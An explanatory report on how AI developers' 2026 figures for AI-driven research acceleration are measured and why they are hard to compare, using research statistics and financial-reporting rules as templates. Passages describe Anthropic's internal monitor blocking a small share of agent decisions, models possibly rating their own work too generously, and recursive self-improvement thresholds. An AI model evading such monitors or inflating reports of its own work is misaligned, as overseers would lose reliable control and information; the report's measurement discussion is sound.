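# Research statistics, carbon accounting and financial reporting as templates for comparable AI acceleration figures

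## What an AI acceleration figure measures, and what makes two figures comparable

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. It includes research into their capabilities, safety and security, as well as the engineering that supports this research. Developers, meaning the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models and report on their own research, now give a growing part of this work to the models, and some have started to quantify that part. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported two examples in September 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said Claude "leads" 26% of its R&D, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, posted an update on automating its own research.

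Acceleration, strictly speaking, is how much faster research or capability advances than it would have without AI's help. Few published figures measure this directly. Most measure something close to it, using the developer's own method, so a reader comparing two figures can't tell whether the companies' acceleration differs or only their methods do. People working in research statistics, greenhouse gas accounting and financial reporting faced the same problem earlier and wrote rules to address it.

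### What the work consists of

There is no agreed description of the activities that make up AI R&D. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, attribute this to the field being new and changing quickly. They start with the two jobs that drive research at most frontier companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results, and decide which ideas deserve computing power ("compute"). Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and collect or generate datasets. The two jobs overlap considerably.

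*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work into sequential stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It puts writing and debugging code under experiment design, while the CSET report assigns design to scientists and code to engineers. Because coding is one of the areas where AI currently helps most, a developer that announced "AI now does most of our experiment design" would be making a modest claim under Chan and colleagues' scheme but a startling one under CSET's.

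The boundary of AI R&D also varies between definitions. Toner and colleagues define it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and they count the design and manufacture of better chips. Chan and colleagues explicitly include safety and security research, and their four stages have no obvious place for chip manufacturing. The two groups, writing in the same year, would therefore divide by different totals when calculating a share of AI R&D.

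### Four quantities that go by the name of acceleration

An automation share is the fraction of research work that AI performs or leads, measured in code, tasks, hours or money. One of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is compute spending as a percentage of all R&D spending. They reason that this percentage should rise as AI takes over work from staff, but note that it would also rise if chips became more expensive or training runs got bigger. Whatever the unit, the share describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

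To measure a success rate, a developer or an outside group gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) a set of research tasks and counts how many it completes. RE-Bench, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares agents with human experts on machine learning engineering, and OpenAI's PaperBench asks agents to replicate published papers from scratch. Such tests are easy to repeat, and they give early warning because a model must be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it to do so. But the tasks are tidier than real research, the answers may have leaked into the training data, and results depend on the software around the model.

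Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a success rate of roughly 20% in 2024 on CORE-Bench, where a model reruns the code behind a published paper and tries to reproduce the results, and saturation fifteen months later. Benchmarks also cover research unevenly, and Toner and colleagues knew of none for proposing research ideas or setting a research strategy. Anthropic thinks public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which seems right to the extent that they measure what a model could do and not what a company gained from using it.

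A researcher speed-up is how much faster people work with AI than without it. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask them. Chan and colleagues suggest questions such as how many hours a week AI tools save on a given task. They warn that novelty can inflate the answers at first, and that the answers can later drift down as people get used to the tools and raise their idea of what counts as a real boost. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. It takes more work to run an experiment in which some people do a task with AI and others do a matching task without it. Toner and colleagues cite one such study, in which AI made software developers slower in some cases.

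Either way, the figure depends on a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. An experiment can provide a decent baseline for a few hundred tasks. Nobody can observe one for a whole company over a whole year, because the company had AI during that year.

The growth rate of model capability measures the product of AI research and leaves out the researchers. Chan and colleagues would track how much less compute it takes to reach a given test score than it took a year before, so that halving the compute counts as a twofold improvement. Of the four quantities, this one measures progress most directly but is the least informative about its cause, because better data, cleverer algorithms or larger training runs can all produce the gain, with or without AI doing the research. It can also miss a ceiling, since the compute needed to score 50% on a test may fall every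 year while the best score anyone can get stays at 75%.

A high automation share does not necessarily mean fast progress, although people confuse these two measures more easily than any others. Work that depends on several steps can go no faster than the steps AI hasn't sped up. If AI writes nearly all the code but people still have to review it and decide what to try next, progress is limited by how fast they can review and decide. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

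The share of code written by AI can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of its merged code, although research there does not yet appear to move twice as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the company's constraint as Claude's output grew. The share can also understate a speedup. Chan and colleagues describe a developer that has automated everything except one human task; automating that last task could set off a burst of progress while the share barely changes.

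### Comparable is not the same as uniform

Accountants have a working definition of comparability in the IASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), which guides the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) when it writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) for company accounts. HKICPA's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), the edition from the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants, defines comparability as the characteristic that "enables users to identify and understand similarities in, and differences among, items". Consistency, meaning the same method for the same item, is only a means to comparability. Uniformity is different from comparability and can harm it, because comparable accounts must make like things look alike without hiding the differences between unlike things.

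IASB's *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a paper by the board's staff, gives the example of two airlines that both list "aircraft" in their accounts. One flies freight and the other passengers, or one flies long routes and the other short ones, and the planes lose value at different rates. The entries look comparable because their labels match, but a reader can't safely compare them without knowing how each company uses its planes.

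The same could easily happen with code. Suppose two developers both report the percentage of merged code that AI wrote, but one merges its experiment scripts and the other throws them away. Their figures would have the same label and formula but cover different work.

Too much freedom in choosing methods is also a problem. The Framework accepts that there may be several faithful ways to represent one thing, but holds that permitting all of them diminishes comparability. The staff paper gives an example from 2013, when the European Securities and Markets Authority found that the makeup of interest income and expense differed so much between banks that their net interest margins were of limited use for comparison. In practice, two figures on AI research are comparable if a reader can attribute the difference between them to the things measured rather than to the methods.

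That test applies both across firms and over time, and IASB staff doubted that one set of accounts could always satisfy everyone who wants both comparisons. A developer that keeps its own index unchanged for five years can compare its figures over time, but not with its rivals' figures. If it then switches to an index the whole industry uses, it can compare itself with the others, but its new figures are no longer comparable with its old ones unless it recalculates the old ones. A government needs the comparison over time to find out whether research is speeding up, and the one across firms to find out which company is furthest along.

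AI also makes figures harder to compare over time because it changes the work being measured. Chan and colleagues note that once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and so leave the hours it saves them out of the next survey.

### Five devices

The older reporting systems rely on five devices between them, and each removes a particular error.

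- A shared definition settles what counts as AI R&D and what counts as AI doing it, so that two companies don't give one name to different work.
- A boundary rule settles which entities, activities and periods a figure covers, and stops a company from bettering its number by leaving things out.
- A fixed method and base year tie later figures to one past period, which the company restates when its structure or its method changes; otherwise a new way of counting can pass for progress.
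- A reconciliation is a line-by-line bridge from a company's own measure to a figure that a common standard defines, and it keeps readers from taking a gap between definitions for a gap between companies.
- Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether a figure follows its criteria, the written rules for it. It is there to catch mistakes and flattering interpretations that the company's own staff let through.

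None of these makes a counterfactual baseline observable, but accountants routinely estimate values they can't observe. Under the HKICPA text, nobody can determine whether such an estimate is accurate, but it can still be a faithful representation if the company clearly describes it as an estimate, explains the limits of the estimation process, and makes no errors in choosing and applying that process. An outsider can check the inputs and repeat the calculation.

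When the most relevant estimate is too uncertain to be a faithful representation, the most useful information may include a slightly less relevant estimate that is less uncertain. An automation share is arguably such a fallback for acceleration. It may be more than slightly less relevant, though, because under Amdahl's law the work that isn't automated limits the overall speedup.

### Who wants comparable figures, and what they have now

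The CSET report grew out of a closed day-and-a-half workshop in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. They disagreed about how far automation would go, but broadly agreed that an extreme version was possible and that governments should prepare for it. In that version, research would speed up inside companies with few outward signs until the resulting systems came into use.

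Governments have the clearest need for AI acceleration figures. Chan and colleagues list the decisions governments face: what developers must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and where to set regulatory thresholds given the actual pace of automation.

Outside researchers want the figures to test forecasts. One camp expects automation to compound into very rapid gains, and another expects it to stall. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that better data may not settle the disagreement, because when AI takes over more tasks, the first camp sees momentum and the second replies that those were the easy tasks. Comparable figures would at least remove disputes about counting.

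Developers need such figures for their own safety rules, two of which Chan and colleagues quote. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D is compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which is a growth rate. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is an impact equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. This is closer to a researcher speed-up. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other, so outsiders can't tell which company's threshold is stricter.

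The evidence available to all these people is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to Toner and colleagues. The reasons they give are that companies often lack incentives to spend much on collecting the data, that the data may reveal how their research works, and that they may have reason to share selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investors. Selective sharing is the biggest problem for comparability, because it means the gaps are probably not random.

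According to the CSET report, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, do little about these indicators. The report describes a two-tier option in which companies would give detailed figures to government and general ones to the public. It also cautions that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded in the informal conversations that officials now find useful. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to government, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Companies would still need a shared definition, because their figures can't be added together unless they all count the same thing.

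Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's figures as a way to give the public, third parties and governments a better view. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also says other developers could publish comparable measurements regularly, but concedes that standardised methods for them are lacking.

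## The figures AI developers published in 2026

OpenAI published a report on its own research on 6 September 2026, and eleven days later Anthropic released three measurements of what its models do inside the company. In November OpenAI published a second report and proposed one metric that every developer could adopt. Both companies want their rivals to publish figures too. But so far Anthropic rates how much of the work AI leads, while OpenAI counts how many tasks its agents finish, so readers can't compare the two companies' headline figures.

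### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic calls its main measurement the R&D Automation Index. It is an automation share, and it uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the scale, which has six automation levels (AL):

- AL0: AI has no part in the work.
- AL1 and AL2: the steps between no involvement and collaboration.
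- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": given only a general instruction, AI does most of the task itself, and a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously. It spots a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it.

*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕 [Lü], 2026) retells Anthropic's example of AL4, in which a data pipeline fails overnight. An engineer hands Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the pipeline. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, deals with any new problems, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. At AL5, Claude would do this without anyone needing to hand it the report.

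Anthropic built the index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which placed 26% of the company's AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

By subtraction, between 64% and 74% of the work was at AL3. According to Lü, Anthropic admits that the line between AL3 and AL4 is partly subjective. A slightly more generous rater who moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level would raise the headline figure from 26% to at least 32%, even if no one at Anthropic worked differently.

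The steep rise since February is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If AI's part in a typical task grows at a steady rate, the share of tasks above a fixed threshold will barely change for months, then rise quickly as most tasks cross it, and then flatten. So a jump from 1% to 26% doesn't necessarily mean that the models improved unusually fast in those six months.

Written records also cover some kinds of research work more fully than others. An agent may log every step, while a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about which experiment to run may leave no record. An index based on these records could therefore overstate AI's share of the work unless the company corrects for unrecorded work.

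According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a difficulty. Claude might rate Claude's work too generously. A newer model may also rate the same Slack thread differently from an older one, so the February and August figures are comparable only if the same model, with the same instructions, rated both months.

Anthropic says that comparisons between developers would need a common method and outside verification. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow frontier AI development, so the index would partly measure policy.

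### Safety compute and agent oversight

The other two measurements concern how Anthropic divides its compute and how it oversees its agents. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That seems right, because a chip's running time leaves a record that an outsider could check, whereas whether Claude "led" a task is a matter of judgement.

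Figures for verifiable inputs such as compute still need to state which activities they cover. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven R&D alone, which is a narrower set of activities. A company that wanted to look careful could publish only the higher figure.

A single week is also a short reporting period. If a large training run had started on 14 July, the safety share would have dropped even with no change in the safety teams' compute use. Business Today reports that Anthropic regards its estimates as conservative. The company also cautions, as Raj notes, that safety research can take a lot of staff time and little compute.

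OpenAI measures safety effort in staff time. Its documented workweeks on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing researchers moved to this work. This growth rate cannot be converted into a share of compute, which is what Anthropic reports, so the two figures do not show which company puts more effort into safety.

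The oversight figures have a similar problem with units. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions, and its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. But decisions have no standard size. If another developer's software splits the same job into ten times as many steps, its block rate could be ten times lower even if its monitor stops the same number of bad actions.

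### How OpenAI estimates whether its agents succeed

OpenAI's two reports are both titled *Research acceleration*. The September 2026 report is subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", and the November report is subtitled "The jagged frontier".

In the September report, OpenAI estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them during their normal work. Another AI agent, the classifier, judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. OpenAI groups the tasks by difficulty, measured by the estimated time a person would need, and omits points on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

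This method has an advantage over benchmarks such as RE-Bench because it uses tasks that researchers wanted done. But the exclusions may make the agents look more capable than they are, because it is easier to establish whether a training run started than whether an analysis was good, and agents are probably better at the first kind of task.

In the November report the estimated success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The averages hide a wide spread:

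| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers broader categories, giving 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

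With a spread this wide, the average depends heavily on what people ask agents to do. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and never improved at either, their overall success rate would be 38.5% when monitoring made up a quarter of their tasks and 65.5% when it made up three quarters. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

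Statisticians deal with this by holding the mix fixed. OpenAI could weight every later month's success rates by the mix of tasks its researchers delegated in March. The result would be less representative of October's work but a better guide to whether the agents had improved.

The reports also count success differently. In September OpenAI said that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November headline is about tasks that agents finish on their own. Combining the two series would therefore mix assisted and unassisted work.

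### Usage, spending and what researchers would give up

OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The November report gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which Infobae describes as eleven times the level in May.

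One company reported figures of 3.1 and 5.7 for the same activity within three months, but the first is per human workday and the second is per calendar day, which includes weekends. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday, so the increase would be much larger than the difference between the published figures.

Spending on agents also rose. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The 90th percentile in October was $23,000. List prices make usage easy to add up, but they aren't what the agents cost OpenAI, and a price change would move the figure even if nobody's work changed. Higher spending may also mean that people are leaving agents to run on less valuable tasks.

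OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The median would probably differ if OpenAI counted only those who run experiments. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since the series began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its compute grew over the same period. OpenAI can't say how many of those experiments people would have run without agents.

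According to iXBT, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

These answers are closer to a researcher speed-up than the usage figures are, but converting them into one requires an assumption about how output depends on headcount or compute. Some respondents might accept 60% of their team with agents in place of the whole team without them. If output is proportional to headcount, that answer implies that agents multiply the team's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, the multiplier falls to about 1.3. The compute answer gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4, if output is proportional to compute. So even if everyone answered accurately, the survey is consistent with quite different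 amounts of acceleration.

Infobae reported that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. The poll's wording closely resembles OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement. The researchers were comparing a tool they use every day with an arrangement they had to imagine, and their preference doesn't measure how much faster they work.

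OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. They credited few of the ideas to agents, although agents were finishing many tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with all of the core ideas in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

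### A capability index, and the call for mandatory reports

OpenAI measures research output with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. iXBT reports that frontier models gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version from August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year from late 2024. The 17% difference could reflect faster progress, but it could equally come from the different starting dates or from differences between the two versions of the index. Recalculating both rates from the same date with the same version would help to settle this.

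The September report shows how much a figure can depend on which models it covers. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing capacity used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Reinforcement learning capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A report on Astra alone would have shown a sharp slowdown, although total reinforcement learning capacity hardly changed.

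Both reports call for mandatory disclosure. OpenAI believes that developers "should be required to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement", which it defines as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems. It adds that its reporting doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement more narrowly than OpenAI. In Raj's account, it means that a model builds its successor fully autonomously, which hasn't happened yet. By OpenAI's definition, it is arguably under way, since the company believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research. A law that required indicators of recursive self-improvement would have to specify one of these definitions before anyone could comply with it.

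### Code shares and direct estimates of speed

The share of code that AI writes is an older and simpler figure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's figure was 80% of merged code, meaning code that has entered the company's main codebase. The two figures are hard to compare because they are far apart in date, Google's describes new code rather than merged code, and Google writes a great deal of software unrelated to AI.

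Other developers have made claims without percentages, and Lü reports two of them. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, proposed a circuit design that Google has built into its next AI chip. Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu said that an agent did most of the work of deploying one of the company's models on domestic chips in two weeks. The circuit design counts as AI R&D only under a definition as broad as CSET's.

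Anthropic has also published direct estimates of speed in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a card for Claude Haiku. The second estimate covers only public models. Adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, which is another effect of the reporting boundary.

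METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a similar figure from outside the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's reviewers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

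### Perplexity as a common metric

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text that the model hasn't trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results:

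log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. The range that Pachocki is wary of begins at about 50%.

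Pachocki wants the metric to support common limits. Developers would promise not to train models past a certain value, on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such limits could work without a counterfactual baseline, since they depend on how capable a model is and not on why it became so. Readers would also learn little from them about acceleration by AI. Perplexity fell steeply in 2026, and he attributes most of the fall to long-term research and compute investments and a smaller part to automation.

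Pachocki concedes four problems. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different datasets, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out advances after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models far more capable. And nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some of what comes next in a text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, a small drop in perplexity could represent a large gain in intelligence.

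The choice of test data matters even when comparing OpenAI's own models. Pachocki reports scores on OpenAI's internal codebase, and he notes that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz considers the metric useful but incomplete. He reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other work after pretraining, so a regulator who tracked only perplexity would have concluded that little progress was being made.

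He also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for that. An example shows why it should. Suppose two models compress a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second's splits it into 200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00, which makes it look much worse despite the equal compression.

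Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference. In the example, both models would score about 0.29 bits per byte (200 divided by 1,000, then divided by the natural logarithm of 2 to convert to bits). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested such a unit in his reply to Pachocki.

Microsoft also offered the first direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so readers can attribute most of the difference to the models. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and said the industry would need different datasets. Those would have to be available to every developer but stay out of everyone's training data, which may be difficult.

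Mowshowitz argued that scores needn't be comparable across companies at first, because how they change within one family of models matters most. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, and he expected securities law to delay its reply because investors can challenge every choice behind a number that a listed company publishes.

Anthropic replied sooner than he expected. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is less convinced that limits should be based on it, and points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. He plots the two companies'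 curves on separate charts. Loss falls on both, but the levels can't show which company is ahead unless both measure loss on the same dataset and in the same unit.

### The figures side by side

Only the perplexity scores of OpenAI and Microsoft share a unit, a dataset and a tokenizer.

| Figure | Unit | Activities covered | Period | Who rated | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 26% at "leads" | Share of AI R&D work | Work in internal records, including Slack | August 2026 | Anthropic's models | Outside evaluators planned; METR assessed acceleration separately |
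| Anthropic: 6% and 12% for safety | Share of compute | All AI R&D; AI-driven R&D only | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Outside evaluators planned |
| OpenAI: 46% and 35% success | Share of tasks | Two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour research tasks | October 2026 | An AI classifier, by the method of the September report | Internal measurement |
| OpenAI: $2,400 a day | Median use per researcher, at list prices | Coding agents in the research organisation | October 2026 | OpenAI | Internal measurement |
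| OpenAI: 40% of headcount or 30% of compute | Resources staff would give up | Three months' use of coding agents | Published November 2026 | 101 research staff | Internal survey |
| OpenAI: 16.4 points a year | Points on its version of Epoch AI's index | Capabilities of frontier models | From August 2025 | OpenAI | Internal measurement |
| OpenAI: 0.99 to about 0.76 | Log-perplexity per token | Pretraining, tested on OpenAI's codebase | From GPT-3.5 onwards | OpenAI | Internal measurement |
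| Microsoft: 0.819 | Log-perplexity per token | Pretraining, tested on OpenAI's dataset | Published November 2026 | Microsoft | Internal measurement |

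## The Frascati Manual: how countries agreed what counts as research and development

The Frascati Manual is the international handbook for measuring research and development. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes it, and statistics offices around the world use it to survey companies, universities and government laboratories. It lets statisticians in Norway and Japan ask about research in the same terms, but AI developers don't yet have shared terms of this kind.

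The manual is named after a town in Italy. According to the foreword of the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), national experts met there in June 1963 and produced the first official version, although the OECD's website dates their first agreement to 1962. The OECD has since revised the manual six times. More than 120 experts from nearly 40 countries and international organisations took part in the latest revision, the 2015 edition, which is still current.

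Since 2008, the international rules for national accounts, which countries use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), have treated research spending as investment and relied on the Frascati definition to identify it. A mistake in counting research can therefore carry over into GDP.

### A definition and five criteria

The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of available knowledge. *Definitions of Research and Development* gives the definition from an earlier edition of the Frascati Manual, and the wording is nearly the same. This consistency helps statisticians compare a country's R&D over time.

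The definition is too general to settle many cases, so the OECD adds five criteria. An activity must meet all of them:

- **Novel.** The work aims at new findings. In a company, they must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so copying and reverse engineering don't count.
- **Creative.** The work rests on original ideas or hypotheses. Routine changes don't count, though inventing a new method for a routine job can.
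- **Uncertain.** At the outset, nobody can say precisely what the result will be or how much time and money it will take.
- **Systematic.** Someone has planned and budgeted for the work, and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
- **Transferable or reproducible.** Other researchers could use or repeat the results. A company may keep them secret as long as its own researchers can find them on record. Failed experiments count too.

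The OECD also sorts R&D into three types, according to the expected use of the results. Basic research has no particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve a product or process, and produces additional knowledge. At an AI developer, a study of why larger models generalise better might be basic research, while a search for ways to reduce false statements would be applied research. Building the resulting technique into the next model would be experimental development. The same people may do all three, so the OECD recommends classifying projects rather than staff.

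### Where research stops

Most disputes concern the end of a project, when research turns into production. Designing, building and testing a prototype is R&D until the prototype has passed its tests and needs no more changes. Building more copies after that does not count as R&D, even if research staff do it. The OECD also excludes routine testing, most data collection and most troubleshooting. But if a fault in a finished product can only be fixed through further research, that work counts as "feedback" R&D.

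Some of the boundaries between R&D and other work are conventions. Drug companies test new medicines in four phases, and the OECD treats the first three as R&D for international comparisons. The fourth, after approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. The OECD could have drawn this line elsewhere, but a company can't move it to improve its own figure.

Software has a stricter test because so much software work involves no research. A software project is R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. New programming languages and more efficient algorithms based on new techniques qualify, but routine maintenance and adding functions to an existing application do not. Debugging counts only before experimental development ends.

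Here is how the criteria apply to three tasks at an AI developer: inventing a training method that needs less compute, finding out why a cluster of chips keeps dropping jobs, and connecting a chatbot to users' calendars.

| Criterion | New training method | Debugging a cluster | Calendar feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Yes, unless the industry already uses it | Usually not | No, if it uses known methods |
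| Creative | Yes | Only if the engineers need a new approach | No |
| Uncertain | Yes | The cause is unknown, but standard methods usually find it | Very little |
| Systematic | Yes, if planned and recorded | Often unplanned | Yes |
| Transferable | Yes, if written up | Sometimes | Yes |
| Result | R&D | Not R&D by itself | Not R&D |

Each of these verdicts could change with the circumstances. If two developers invent the same training method a year apart, the second developer's work fails the novelty test because the method is already in use in the industry. But if the first developer has kept its method secret, the second has no way of knowing and will report the work as R&D in good faith.

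The cluster repair is harder to classify because it depends on what the cluster is running. If the cluster serves customers, the repair is maintenance. If it runs an experiment, the repair comes before the end of experimental development and is part of the project. The same test applies to the failed data pipeline that Anthropic uses to illustrate work that Claude "leads". Repairing the pipeline would count as R&D if it feeds an unfinished model, but not if it tracks the use of a released one. An automation share that includes both kinds of repair mixes research with maintenance, and AI may well be better at maintenance.

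The calendar feature could include some research if, for example, the chatbot needed a new algorithm to decide which of two conflicting appointments mattered more. The developer would then count only the work on the algorithm as research.

The manual doesn't clearly settle how to treat a final training run, probably the most expensive case. Such a run resembles a prototype, which would put its whole cost in R&D. It also resembles the first power station of a new design, which engineers build partly to learn from and partly to generate electricity. For projects like that, the OECD counts only the extra cost due to their experimental nature. If a run costs $1 billion and only $100 million of that is due to experimentation, the reported figure would be $1 billion under the first analogy and $100 million under the second. AI research would need a convention for final training runs, like the one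 for drug trials.

### From a definition to a spending figure

Research money often passes through several organisations. A ministry may fund a university that pays a company to build an instrument. If statisticians added up what all three spent on research, they would count the same money two or three times. They therefore ask the organisation that performs the research how much it spent. They call spending on research done inside the organisation "intramural", and record research that it buys from others separately, as "extramural".

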